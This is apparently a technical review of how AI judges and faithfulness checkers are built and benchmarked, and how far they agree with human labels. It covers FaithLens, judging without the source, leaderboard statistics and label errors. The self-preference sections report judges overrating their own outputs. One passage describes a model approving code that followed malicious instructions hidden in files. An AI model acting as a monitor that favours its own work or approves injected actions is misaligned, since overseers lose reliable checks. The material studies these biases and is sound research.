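Running a large general model on every document is expensive, so researchers also train small judges. FaithLens is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that gives a verdict and an explanation. Its training had four steps:

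1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, judged claims from public datasets and explained each verdict.
2. Si and colleagues discarded examples with a wrong verdict, examples whose explanation did not make the small model more confident of the right verdict, and examples that did not help it with at least half of a varied set of other claims. This left 28,000 of 52,000 examples.
3. The small model learned to imitate the remaining examples.
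4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers for each claim. An answer earned one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an ordinary Llama model of the same size to the right verdict.

The last point rewards explanations that another model can use, but an explanation that only asserted the right verdict might earn it too. People compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples and found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, with the rest tied.

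Eleven of the 12 test sets come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. FaithLens averaged 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 82.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 80.7 for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The Llama model had scored 56.3 before training.

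FaithLens has a narrow and uneven lead over GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the sets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. Most of FaithLens's lead came from BBC summaries (79.0 against 72.7) and meeting summaries (87.2 against 79.8). Its advantage in cost is much clearer, at about 10 cents for 1,200 verdicts against $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a newer trained judge, Jev, meant to detect many kinds of AI failure. On three test sets from LLM-AggreFact and another benchmark, SummEdits, it had AUCs of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.85, which aren't comparable with FaithLens's F1 scores. In one false alarm, Jev gave a probability of 0.61 to 0.78 that an answer was bad, even though the answer mentioned a false detail and then retracted it, perhaps because the wording of the question led Jev to count the earlier mistake.

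### Why a judge needs the source

FaithLens always receives the document, but many general-purpose judges receive only a user's request and the answer. The bridge example shows why such a judge cannot tell whether a document supports its summary. Suppose a second town publishes a report without the condition: "The council approved the bridge repair on Tuesday, seven votes to two. Work will begin in May." A summarizer might produce the same summary for both towns: "The council approved the repair. Work will begin in May." Only the second town's report supports this summary.

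A judge that receives only the summary has exactly the same input in both cases. If it flags the summary with probability $q$, its detection rate is $q$ and its false-alarm rate is also $q$, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A more capable model or a better prompt might change $q$, but balanced accuracy would stay at 50%. This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its origin.

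In practice, language models can judge consistency better than chance without seeing the source, because supported and unsupported summaries usually differ in their wording. Some errors sound odd, and the model's own knowledge may help it catch others. How much these clues help has to be measured by experiment.

### The same judge with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judges on public datasets with and without the source. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't give a figure. A judge that received only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also received the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

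The three researchers, who work at a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions before each run, but the dated record is in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check it. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. They had derived many of the predictions from cybernetics, the theory of control systems, and most of the numerical ones failed. The individual measurements are therefore more useful than the theory, though some are stronger than others.

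Some of the strongest evidence that language models need to see the source comes from a test that compared their verdicts with human labels on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. Without the source, their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%. With it, balanced accuracy was between 77.5% and 79.5%, so the worst result with the source was about 19 points above the best without it.

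More capable judges did score higher on another task when they were given the source. They had to quote the faulty text in answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the errors. With the source, their F1 scores ranged from 0.336 for Gemini to 0.476 for Opus. Without it, all three judges scored between 0.185 and 0.217.

A judge without the source can flag too much as well as too little. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of news summary sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. On RAGTruth, the source's effect on detection depends on how the judge's complaints are matched with the marked errors. By a lenient method, the source raised the share of errors Gemini found from 65% to 91%. By a strict method, which gave credit for quoting the right text even if the complaint was wrong, the share fell from 95% to 92%.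 The LLM-AggreFact result doesn't depend on matching.

Showing the judge the source did not always help much. Balanced accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.9% on dialogues and from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents, and both changes were within the margin of error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not make good use of sources that long.

They also tested a checker that has no generative model and instead links each claim to evidence by running a small entailment model many times. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the marked errors in 390 RAGTruth answers, compared with 91.5% for Gemini, and raised fewer false alarms. But on 200 pairs of good and bad summaries from another dataset, it flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones, apparently because it treated paraphrases as unsupported. A general language model still has an advantage on abstractive summaries.

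### Choosing what to include

A judge may need only the source sentences nearest to each claim. In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues selected the three nearest sentences for each claim, which came to 11% of the source. Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors with only these sentences, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and this rise made the test fail the criterion the researchers had set. When they removed the nearest sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled.

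This was a single run with one judge on question answering, and its average could hide a weakness. A search for the nearest sentences may miss an exception that uses different words, leaving the judge with the same problem as in the two-town example.

Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while detection fell by only half a point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy on long-document summaries from 70.0% to 66.5%.

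Adding a reference summary did more harm. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini four different combinations of material for the news summaries:

| Material given with the summary | Sentences with errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

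Giving the judge the reference along with the article more than doubled the false alarms, even though the reference was a correct, human-written summary of the same article. This is probably because a reference includes only some of the article's facts. If the reference for the bridge story leaves out the vote, a judge that relies on it will flag "seven votes to two" as unsupported. The judge may have relied on the reference even when it had both because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

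On questions with one correct answer, balanced accuracy was 91.9% with the reference answer alone, compared with 85.2% with the supporting text. Part of this advantage arises simply because a correct answer repeats the reference.

Giving a model an irrelevant document can cause more false alarms than giving it none. Gemini raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 when the researchers replaced the right source with one from another RAGTruth item.

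### When a model acts on the judge's reports

Developers often send a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the text and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the judge lacks the material it needs. Their main test used IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which together had to meet 1,664 requirements. Each model then revised its own responses after receiving a report from Gemini, and the program counted how many requirements the revised responses met.

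The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. This fell to 70% when the models revised using reports from a judge that had been given the response but not the task, and rose to 87% when they were told to revise without a report. With the reports, the models fixed 90 failures, compared with 98 without them, but broke 331 requirements that they had already met, compared with 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as failures, and the models broke the other 146 while making other changes.

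On a subset of 300 responses, further rounds reduced the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

This judge had even less information than most judges in practice, which usually receive at least the user's request. In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues gave it the request but removed the detailed requirements, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, so hiding only part of the task also does damage.

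They repeated the one-round experiment on factual questions and arithmetic problems. On the questions, the judge without the source did receive the question itself.

| Feedback before revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
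| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed reports were clearly worse than no report only on IFEval. On the factual questions, the results with and without these reports are too close to distinguish. On arithmetic, the bare instruction to revise did far more damage than the reports did, perhaps because it implied an error when most solutions were right.

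Even the informed Gemini judge helped little on the factual questions, and the model solved slightly fewer arithmetic problems after its reports than before. But when the researchers replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, the informed judge's reports improved results on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. The uninformed Haiku judge lowered all three, so missing material did harm with both judges.

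### Do judges favour their own summaries?

A model may judge a summary that it also wrote. Panickssery and colleagues used 2,000 news articles to test for self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized the articles and then compared summaries by different writers, judging overall quality, not just whether the source supported the summary.

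All three models tended to favour their own summaries. Without human ratings, a model that prefers its own summaries may be right, but not every judge could have been. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 70%, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own to GPT-4's with 55%, the total would exceed 100%, so at least one judge would have to be overrating its own summaries. The actual totals exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

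The models could also recognize their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of other writers with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell with recognition, which suggested that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) extended the work to open-ended tasks and tried to reduce the bias by changing the style of the responses and the data used in the last stages of training. But it left a more basic problem unsolved, which is that a judge may choose its own bad answer because the question is hard for it, and might choose any other bad answer just as readily.

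Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge rated its own answer higher, the difference would be true self-preference. They repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was worse. When GPT-4's own summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article was the worse of two, GPT-4 gave it, on average, a 49% probability of being better. It gave inferior summaries by other models a probability about 18 points higher. The difference was 23 points on BBC articles, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. There were only 59 to 173 such cases per model and dataset, but there was no sign of self-preference in them.

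Across all the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers on certain tasks.

Strict yes-or-no criteria do not always remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether responses met requirements that a program could verify. On a coding benchmark, most judges overlooked failures in their own programs more often than failures in programs by unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook failures in its own programs, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. Some of this may not be favouritism, since a model that misread a problem when writing a program may misread it again when judging. The practical risk is similar either way. A majority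 vote of five models from different families reduced the bias on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but did not eliminate it.

Telling a judge who wrote something can also affect its ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose story elements from a fixed list and then rate the choices, so that no judge could recognize its own writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Whether or not the labels were true, judges rated a set of choices about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model".

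*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse for code and computer actions. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, but the position of the text in the conversation mattered. Models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when another model or a person had. Labels may have mattered more in the other study because its task, judging which story elements are best, has no right answer.

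## How well do checkers agree with people?

In late 2026 the best checkers have a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of labelled claims, which is far better than the 50% expected from chance. But two checkers with nearly the same score can flag different claims, and a checker that does well on single claims can still be wrong about which of two summarizers makes fewer errors.

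### From FRANK to LLM-AggreFact

Researchers tested the early checkers on small datasets of their own, which made the results hard to compare. In 2021 Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov released FRANK, a set of 2,250 news summaries in which people had sorted the errors into seven types:

- the wrong action or relation
- the wrong person or thing
- the wrong circumstances, such as time or place
- a pronoun with a wrong or unclear reference
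- a wrong link between statements, such as a false cause
- information from outside the article
- grammar too poor to interpret.

A dropped condition has no type of its own, though it might count as an error of circumstances. The types let researchers see which errors each checker caught, and different checkers were good at catching different types.

*TRUE* (2022) converted 11 existing datasets to a yes-or-no label for each text, so that researchers could score individual verdicts. AggreFact (2023) pooled nine datasets and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. This grouping showed that much of the recent progress in checking was limited to summaries by older systems. Summarizers make different errors as they improve, so a checker's high score on an old benchmark may be weak evidence of how well it works on the summaries people want to check today.

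LLM-AggreFact followed in 2024. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, each item consists of one or more documents, a claim and a yes-or-no label, and the items come from 11 datasets. Two of these datasets contain news summaries, two contain summaries of interviews and meetings, and most of the others contain answers by chatbots and search engines. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, giving each equal weight.

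AggreFact's lesson also applies to its successor. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) lists the systems that produced the successor's claims, and the newest are of the GPT-4 generation. The news summaries taken from AggreFact come from the older BART, T5 and PEGASUS.

### The best scores in 2026

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) last checked the leaderboard on 15 November 2026, when the five highest averages ranged from 78.5% to 79.5%. All five belonged to decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability but write no text. Jev is one of them, and the leader was Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. One of the two leading checkers that Godbole and Jia tested for their 2025 paper scored 77.4%, so the best score has risen by only about two points since then. Errors in the human labels account for some of the remaining disagreement. The scores of about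 86 that Si and colleagues reported for FaithLens and GPT-5.2 aren't comparable, because they are F1 scores on a cleaned version of the benchmark with an extra dataset.

Hobbs and Hinson's own checker, GauntletScore, which their company sells, combines the answers of two decision models and a general language model. It scored 79.51%, against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. That lead means nothing. One of the 11 datasets, the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them adds

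$$\frac{1}{57} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{11} = 0.08 \text{ percentage points}$$

to the final average, which is more than the whole lead. Hobbs and Hinson themselves put the 95% interval for their score at 78.5% to 80.5%, wide enough to include the top four published systems.

The two checkers are much less alike on the individual datasets:

| Dataset | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
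| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| BBC summaries | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| Interview summaries | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Meeting summaries | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 79.5% | 79.5% |

On the four summary datasets alone, the averages are 75.5% and 76.6%, so the headline figure somewhat overstates how well both check summaries. ExpertQA is hard for every leading system. The CNN and Daily Mail set is unusual because people labelled whole summaries, not single sentences, and a typical unsupported summary is mostly right with one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its decision models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21.

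### FaithBench, a test made of disagreements

FaithBench, released in 2024, contains summaries by ten language models. Its developers ran several popular checkers on the summaries, selected cases where the checkers disagreed, and had experts label them. On these cases, even the best checkers at the time had accuracy near 50%, about the same as chance.

This result looks worse than it is, because choosing items on which checkers disagree pushes scores towards 50%. If a benchmark contains only items on which two checkers give opposite verdicts, exactly one checker is right about each item, so their accuracies average 50%, however good they are in general.

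*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Jev judged 80% of 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 78% correctly. They disagreed on 75 claims, of which Jev judged 41 correctly and Astra 34. On a benchmark made up of only those 75 claims, they would have scored 55% and 45%.

FaithBench used more than two checkers, so the sum is not exact, but the selection works the same way. Selecting cases where checkers disagree also removes the errors they all share. Jev and Astra both misjudged 66 of the 495 claims, and a benchmark of their disagreements would include none of these. A FaithBench score therefore doesn't measure how often a checker errs on ordinary summaries. It is more useful for comparing new checkers on difficult cases, as long as none of them was used in the selection.

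### Equal scores, different flags

Godbole and Jia looked beyond the average scores of five checkers: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three versions of MiniCheck, the largest of which is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They used LLM-AggreFact's validation data and split one of its datasets, RAGTruth, into its four original parts, which made 14 datasets.

Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. Counting RAGTruth as four datasets reverses their order, with averages of 76.7% and 76.9%. Godbole and Jia calculated what share of the claims flagged by at least one of the two checkers were flagged by both. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. It tended to be lowest where unsupported claims were rare. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a summarizer gets wrong would therefore see rather different problems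 depending on the checker.

The two checkers also made different kinds of error. On ExpertQA their balanced accuracies were almost the same, but their error rates were not:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 32% | 60.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 67% | 47% | 60.0% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck caught more of the unsupported claims, but it also flagged nearly half of the supported ones. Which checker was stricter varied by dataset, so someone who had compared them on one kind of text could not assume the same pattern would hold on another.

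### Ranking whole systems

Many people use checkers to compare systems rather than to judge single claims. Vectara gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination, and publishes the rate for each model. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara's leaderboard has tracked these rates since 2023. Hobbs and Hinson quote figures from 22 October 2026 that put GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, at 5.6% and the much newer Gemini 4 Argon at 12.1%. The checker's balanced accuracy alone would not show whether Gemini really makes more errors.

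Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a system's claims are unsupported. A checker with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ will flag a share

$$r = p\,d + (1 - p)\,f$$

of the claims. If $d$ and $f$ are the same for every system and $d$ is larger than $f$, then $r$ rises with $p$, and even a poor checker will rank the systems correctly if it sees enough claims. Take a checker with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. It will flag 41% of the claims from a system that gets 5% wrong, and 44% from a system that gets 20% wrong. The order is right, although both rates are far too high and a single flag is worth very little.

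A good checker can still rank summarizers in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims from any summarizer, but has a false-alarm rate of 5% for one that copies and 15% for one that rephrases. Its balanced accuracy is then 92.5% on the copier's claims and 87.5% on the rephraser's. If 10% of the copier's claims and 5% of the rephraser's are unsupported, the checker will flag 13.5% of the copier's claims and 18.75% of the rephraser's. The rephraser will look worse even though fewer of its claims are unsupported.

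In Godbole and Jia's data, checkers that were less accurate on individual claims sometimes ranked systems better. The smallest MiniCheck model, built on RoBERTa, had the lowest balanced accuracy of the five checkers on ExpertQA, at 56.7%. It flagged 90.5% of one system's claims, while people found 27.4% unsupported. Yet it put only one of the 15 pairs among the six systems in the wrong order, the best result of the five checkers. Bespoke-MiniCheck got four wrong. On the part of RAGTruth that consists of answers to search queries, the RoBERTa model had the highest balanced accuracy, 79.2%, but got four pairs wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest, 70.2%, and got one wrong. Some of the misordered pairs may be due to chance, because there were only six systems and several were nearly equal.

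The search answers also show how false alarms can distort a comparison between models. People found 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's claims unsupported and 8.4% of Mistral 7B's. Bespoke-MiniCheck flagged 26.2% of Llama's claims and 23.9% of Mistral's, so Llama scored slightly worse even though people found its error rate to be less than half of Mistral's.

In their main test of ranking, Godbole and Jia counted a pair of systems as misordered when the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and the checker's verdicts did not, or the other way round. Over eight datasets with six systems each, GPT-4 Turbo misordered 26% of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%. Neither checker's verdicts ever showed a significant difference in the opposite direction to the human labels, so every mistake was either a missed difference or a false one. These mistakes are less serious than reversed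 rankings, but a false difference can still lead a developer to discard a good system. On the interview summaries, people found almost identical error rates for all six systems, between 18.6% and 20.4%, but GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts showed significant differences in five of the 15 pairs.

The checkers' estimates of a system's error rate were also often far off. In its worst case on the interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.3% of a system's claims when 19.2% were unsupported, an error of 12.9 points. The RoBERTa model flagged 31.4% of the same system's claims. The two checkers had nearly equal balanced accuracies on that dataset (68.5% and 68.8%), so nobody could have told from those scores that GPT-4 Turbo would underestimate this system's error rate and the RoBERTa model would overestimate it.

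The error grew when Godbole and Jia counted a whole summary as unsupported if any of its claims was. By that standard, people rejected 49.0% of the system's summaries and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 19.2%, an error of 29.8 points. Combining several claims into one verdict explains most of the growth. If a summary has three claims and each is unsupported with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsupported is $1 - (1 - p)^3$. A rate of 19.2% per claim gives 47% per summary, and 6.3% gives 18%.

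### Copied wording and distant passages

Godbole and Jia found two biases that help explain why error rates vary so much between kinds of text. They measured the overlap between a claim and its source as the share of the claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source. All five checkers tended to miss unsupported claims with high overlap. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the groups with the most overlap. They also raised more false alarms on supported claims that used different words from the source.

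In the bridge example, all four word pairs in "Work will begin in May" occur in the source, so this is the kind of claim the checkers were most likely to miss.

The other bias affects checkers that split a long source into chunks, because a claim that combines facts from distant passages may have no single chunk that supports it. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck on the same documents twice, once whole and once in chunks of about 500 words. With chunks, it passed fewer claims, both supported and unsupported. The loss was greatest on WiCE. For WiCE documents of more than 500 words, chunking lowered the share of supported claims it passed from 84% to 63%, while the share of unsupported claims it caught rose only from 87% to 91%.

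For claims whose word pairs were spread over several chunks, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" on eight of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. A summarizer that connects the beginning of a report with its end could therefore score worse than one that copies a sentence from page one.

### Do newer checkers still disagree?

The models that Godbole and Jia tested are now old, but Do Rosario and Atef, who work at the company CustomGPT.ai, repeated part of the work with Jev and GPT-6 Astra on a small sample of 495 claims. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims scored 72.4%, so the gap between Jev's two scores was larger than the gap between Jev and Astra.

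Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1%, a gap too large to be chance. But Astra raised more false alarms, flagging 27% of supported claims compared with 18% for Jev.

Their flags overlapped more than those of the older pair. The published counts imply that both checkers flagged 190 of the 265 claims that at least one of them flagged, or 72%. They shared 85% of their correct flags but only 46% of their false ones, so the overlap was higher because 40% of the sample was unsupported. If 10% of the claims had been unsupported and the checkers had behaved the same way, the overlap would have been about 56%.

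Checkers sometimes agree on wrong answers. Jev and Astra made errors on the same claims three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for grading against a list of criteria, where language models repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors. A second checker therefore offers less protection than its individual score suggests, even if its design is quite different.

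Checkers still seem to do worse on long sources. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, one current decision model scored 80.2% on documents of under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, though the two groups also contain different kinds of text. Neither team tested how well current checkers rank systems, so the ranking errors may remain despite the improvement in overlap.

### Choosing a checker by its score

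Hobbs and Hinson also ran the three models inside GauntletScore separately. On a sample of 2,992 claims, averaged over the 11 datasets, they obtained these results:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| General language model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |

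The general model and decision model A are one point apart in balanced accuracy. If each checked 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, at the error rates in the table, decision model A would miss about 32 unsupported claims and raise about 95 false alarms. The general model would miss about 21 and raise about 183. A newspaper that has to correct every published error might prefer the general model, while a team with one part-time reviewer might not have time for its false alarms. Balanced accuracy may not suit either of them because it weights both kinds of error equally.

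Which checker ranks higher can also depend on the measure. For the same verdicts, Astra leads Jev on balanced accuracy, but Jev leads on F1 and on ordinary accuracy (79.8% to 78.4%). The averaging method also changes the score. Jev's balanced accuracy is 73.3% when averaged across 11 datasets and 79.3% when all the claims are pooled.

F1 can be even more misleading. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested checkers that need little compute on 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, got the highest F1 in their main comparison, 0.66, by flagging nearly every summary. Its ordinary accuracy was 49%. A program that flags every summary would get an F1 of 0.67 if exactly half of the summaries contained errors.

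Publishing the detection and false-alarm rates separately would solve part of the problem, but averaging those rates across different kinds of text can still mislead. In Godbole and Jia's data, GPT-4 Turbo caught 84% of the unsupported claims in one set of chatbot reasoning steps and 29% of those in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. They advise having people label a sample of any new kind of text before using a checker on it. The labels can also be used to adjust the checker's threshold.

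## Can the human labels be trusted?

Agreement with human labels is a useful standard only if the labels are right, and some are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They found that 117 claims (6.7%) had the wrong label and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, meaning careful readers could disagree about them.

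### Wrong labels and ambiguous claims

Four language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, judged all 1,749 claims, and at least one model's verdict differed from the human label on about 40% of them. Another model screened the reasoning behind those verdicts and discarded cases where it found gaps or faulty steps, which left 344 claims for two researchers to review. For each claim, they decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. They initially disagreed with each other on 47.6% of the cases, and they corrected some of their own mistakes in a second round. In the end, they found the model clearly wrong on only 68 of the 344.

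Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full datasets, because they had first balanced the labels and removed many claims that were too vague to check. But the rates give a rough idea of how high a score could go. If a perfect checker matched the label on half of the ambiguous claims and on none of the mislabelled ones, it would agree with about 89% of the labels.

Labeling errors were especially common in the CNN and Daily Mail sample. Cleaning the sample reduced the number of unsupported claims from 47 to 21 and increased the number of supported ones from 47 to 62. Many summaries that checkers were supposed to flag therefore had nothing wrong with them.

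The researchers sorted the ambiguous claims by their main cause:

- Contextual ambiguity (38%) arises when the document gives incomplete information. For example, an article about a fashion photographer calls him "Richardson", and the claim calls him "Terry Richardson".
- Linguistic ambiguity (30%) arises when the wording has several readings. A betting company deleted an offensive tweet and called it a joke that meant no offence. The claim says that the company apologized.
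- Knowledge ambiguity (20%) arises when a reader needs outside knowledge. A table of the sounds of the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ, and the claim says that the language has the Spanish ñ, which is the same sound.
- Numerical ambiguity (10%) depends on how much rounding is acceptable. The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198".

Instructions to annotators rarely specify how much outside knowledge they may use. A strict rule that the source alone must establish a claim would settle the matter in principle, but every reader brings some knowledge to a text. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts claims that depend on outside knowledge in a separate category. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters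 six times. Only readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket can confirm this. Of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% needed outside knowledge, and about 15% were wrong or invented. Counting both groups as unsupported would raise the error rate to about 24%, so a benchmark's unwritten policy on common knowledge can substantially change the error rate it reports.

Cleaning the labels also changed the ranking of the checkers. These are the top five of the nine that Seo and colleagues ranked, with their macro F1 scores:

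| Checker | Original labels | Rank | Cleaned labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Part of MiniCheck's fall may come from the method, because the researchers could correct or remove a claim only if one of the four large models had disagreed with its label. They left those four out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably makes similar judgements. Removing a claim on which those two disagree with the label usually removes one of o1's apparent errors too. MiniCheck had agreed with the original labels more often on the ambiguous claims, so removing them helped it less.

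### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples help, perhaps because it is hard to write an instruction that covers every borderline case. Seo and colleagues added nine to the prompt, three each of supported, unsupported and contradicted claims, all with reasoning and a verdict. Scores on the cleaned labels rose for 11 of 12 language models. GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1 went from 85.4 to 88.7, the highest score. Four other sets of nine examples gave GPT-4o between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples made little difference.

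However, the two prompts also had different instructions. In the prompt without examples, the instruction was to accept a claim that the document strongly implied, while in the prompt with examples it was to reject a claim if any information was missing. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stricter rule. GPT-4o passed 91% of the claims with knowledge ambiguity without examples and 66% with them.

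### Does one wrong sentence fail a summary?

Benchmarks that label whole summaries usually count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether the human labels follow this rule. Suppose one sentence in a three-sentence summary is wrong, so the sentence scores are 1, 0 and 1. The summary fails under the rule because its minimum score is 0. But its average score is 0.67, so an annotator who goes by the overall impression might pass it.

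The benchmarks had no sentence labels, so five open language models judged each sentence. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models are accurate, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum of the sentence verdicts than with the average. The correlations in this table are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with average | Models for which the average did better | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
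|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Rest of LLM-AggreFact | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm (long documents) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

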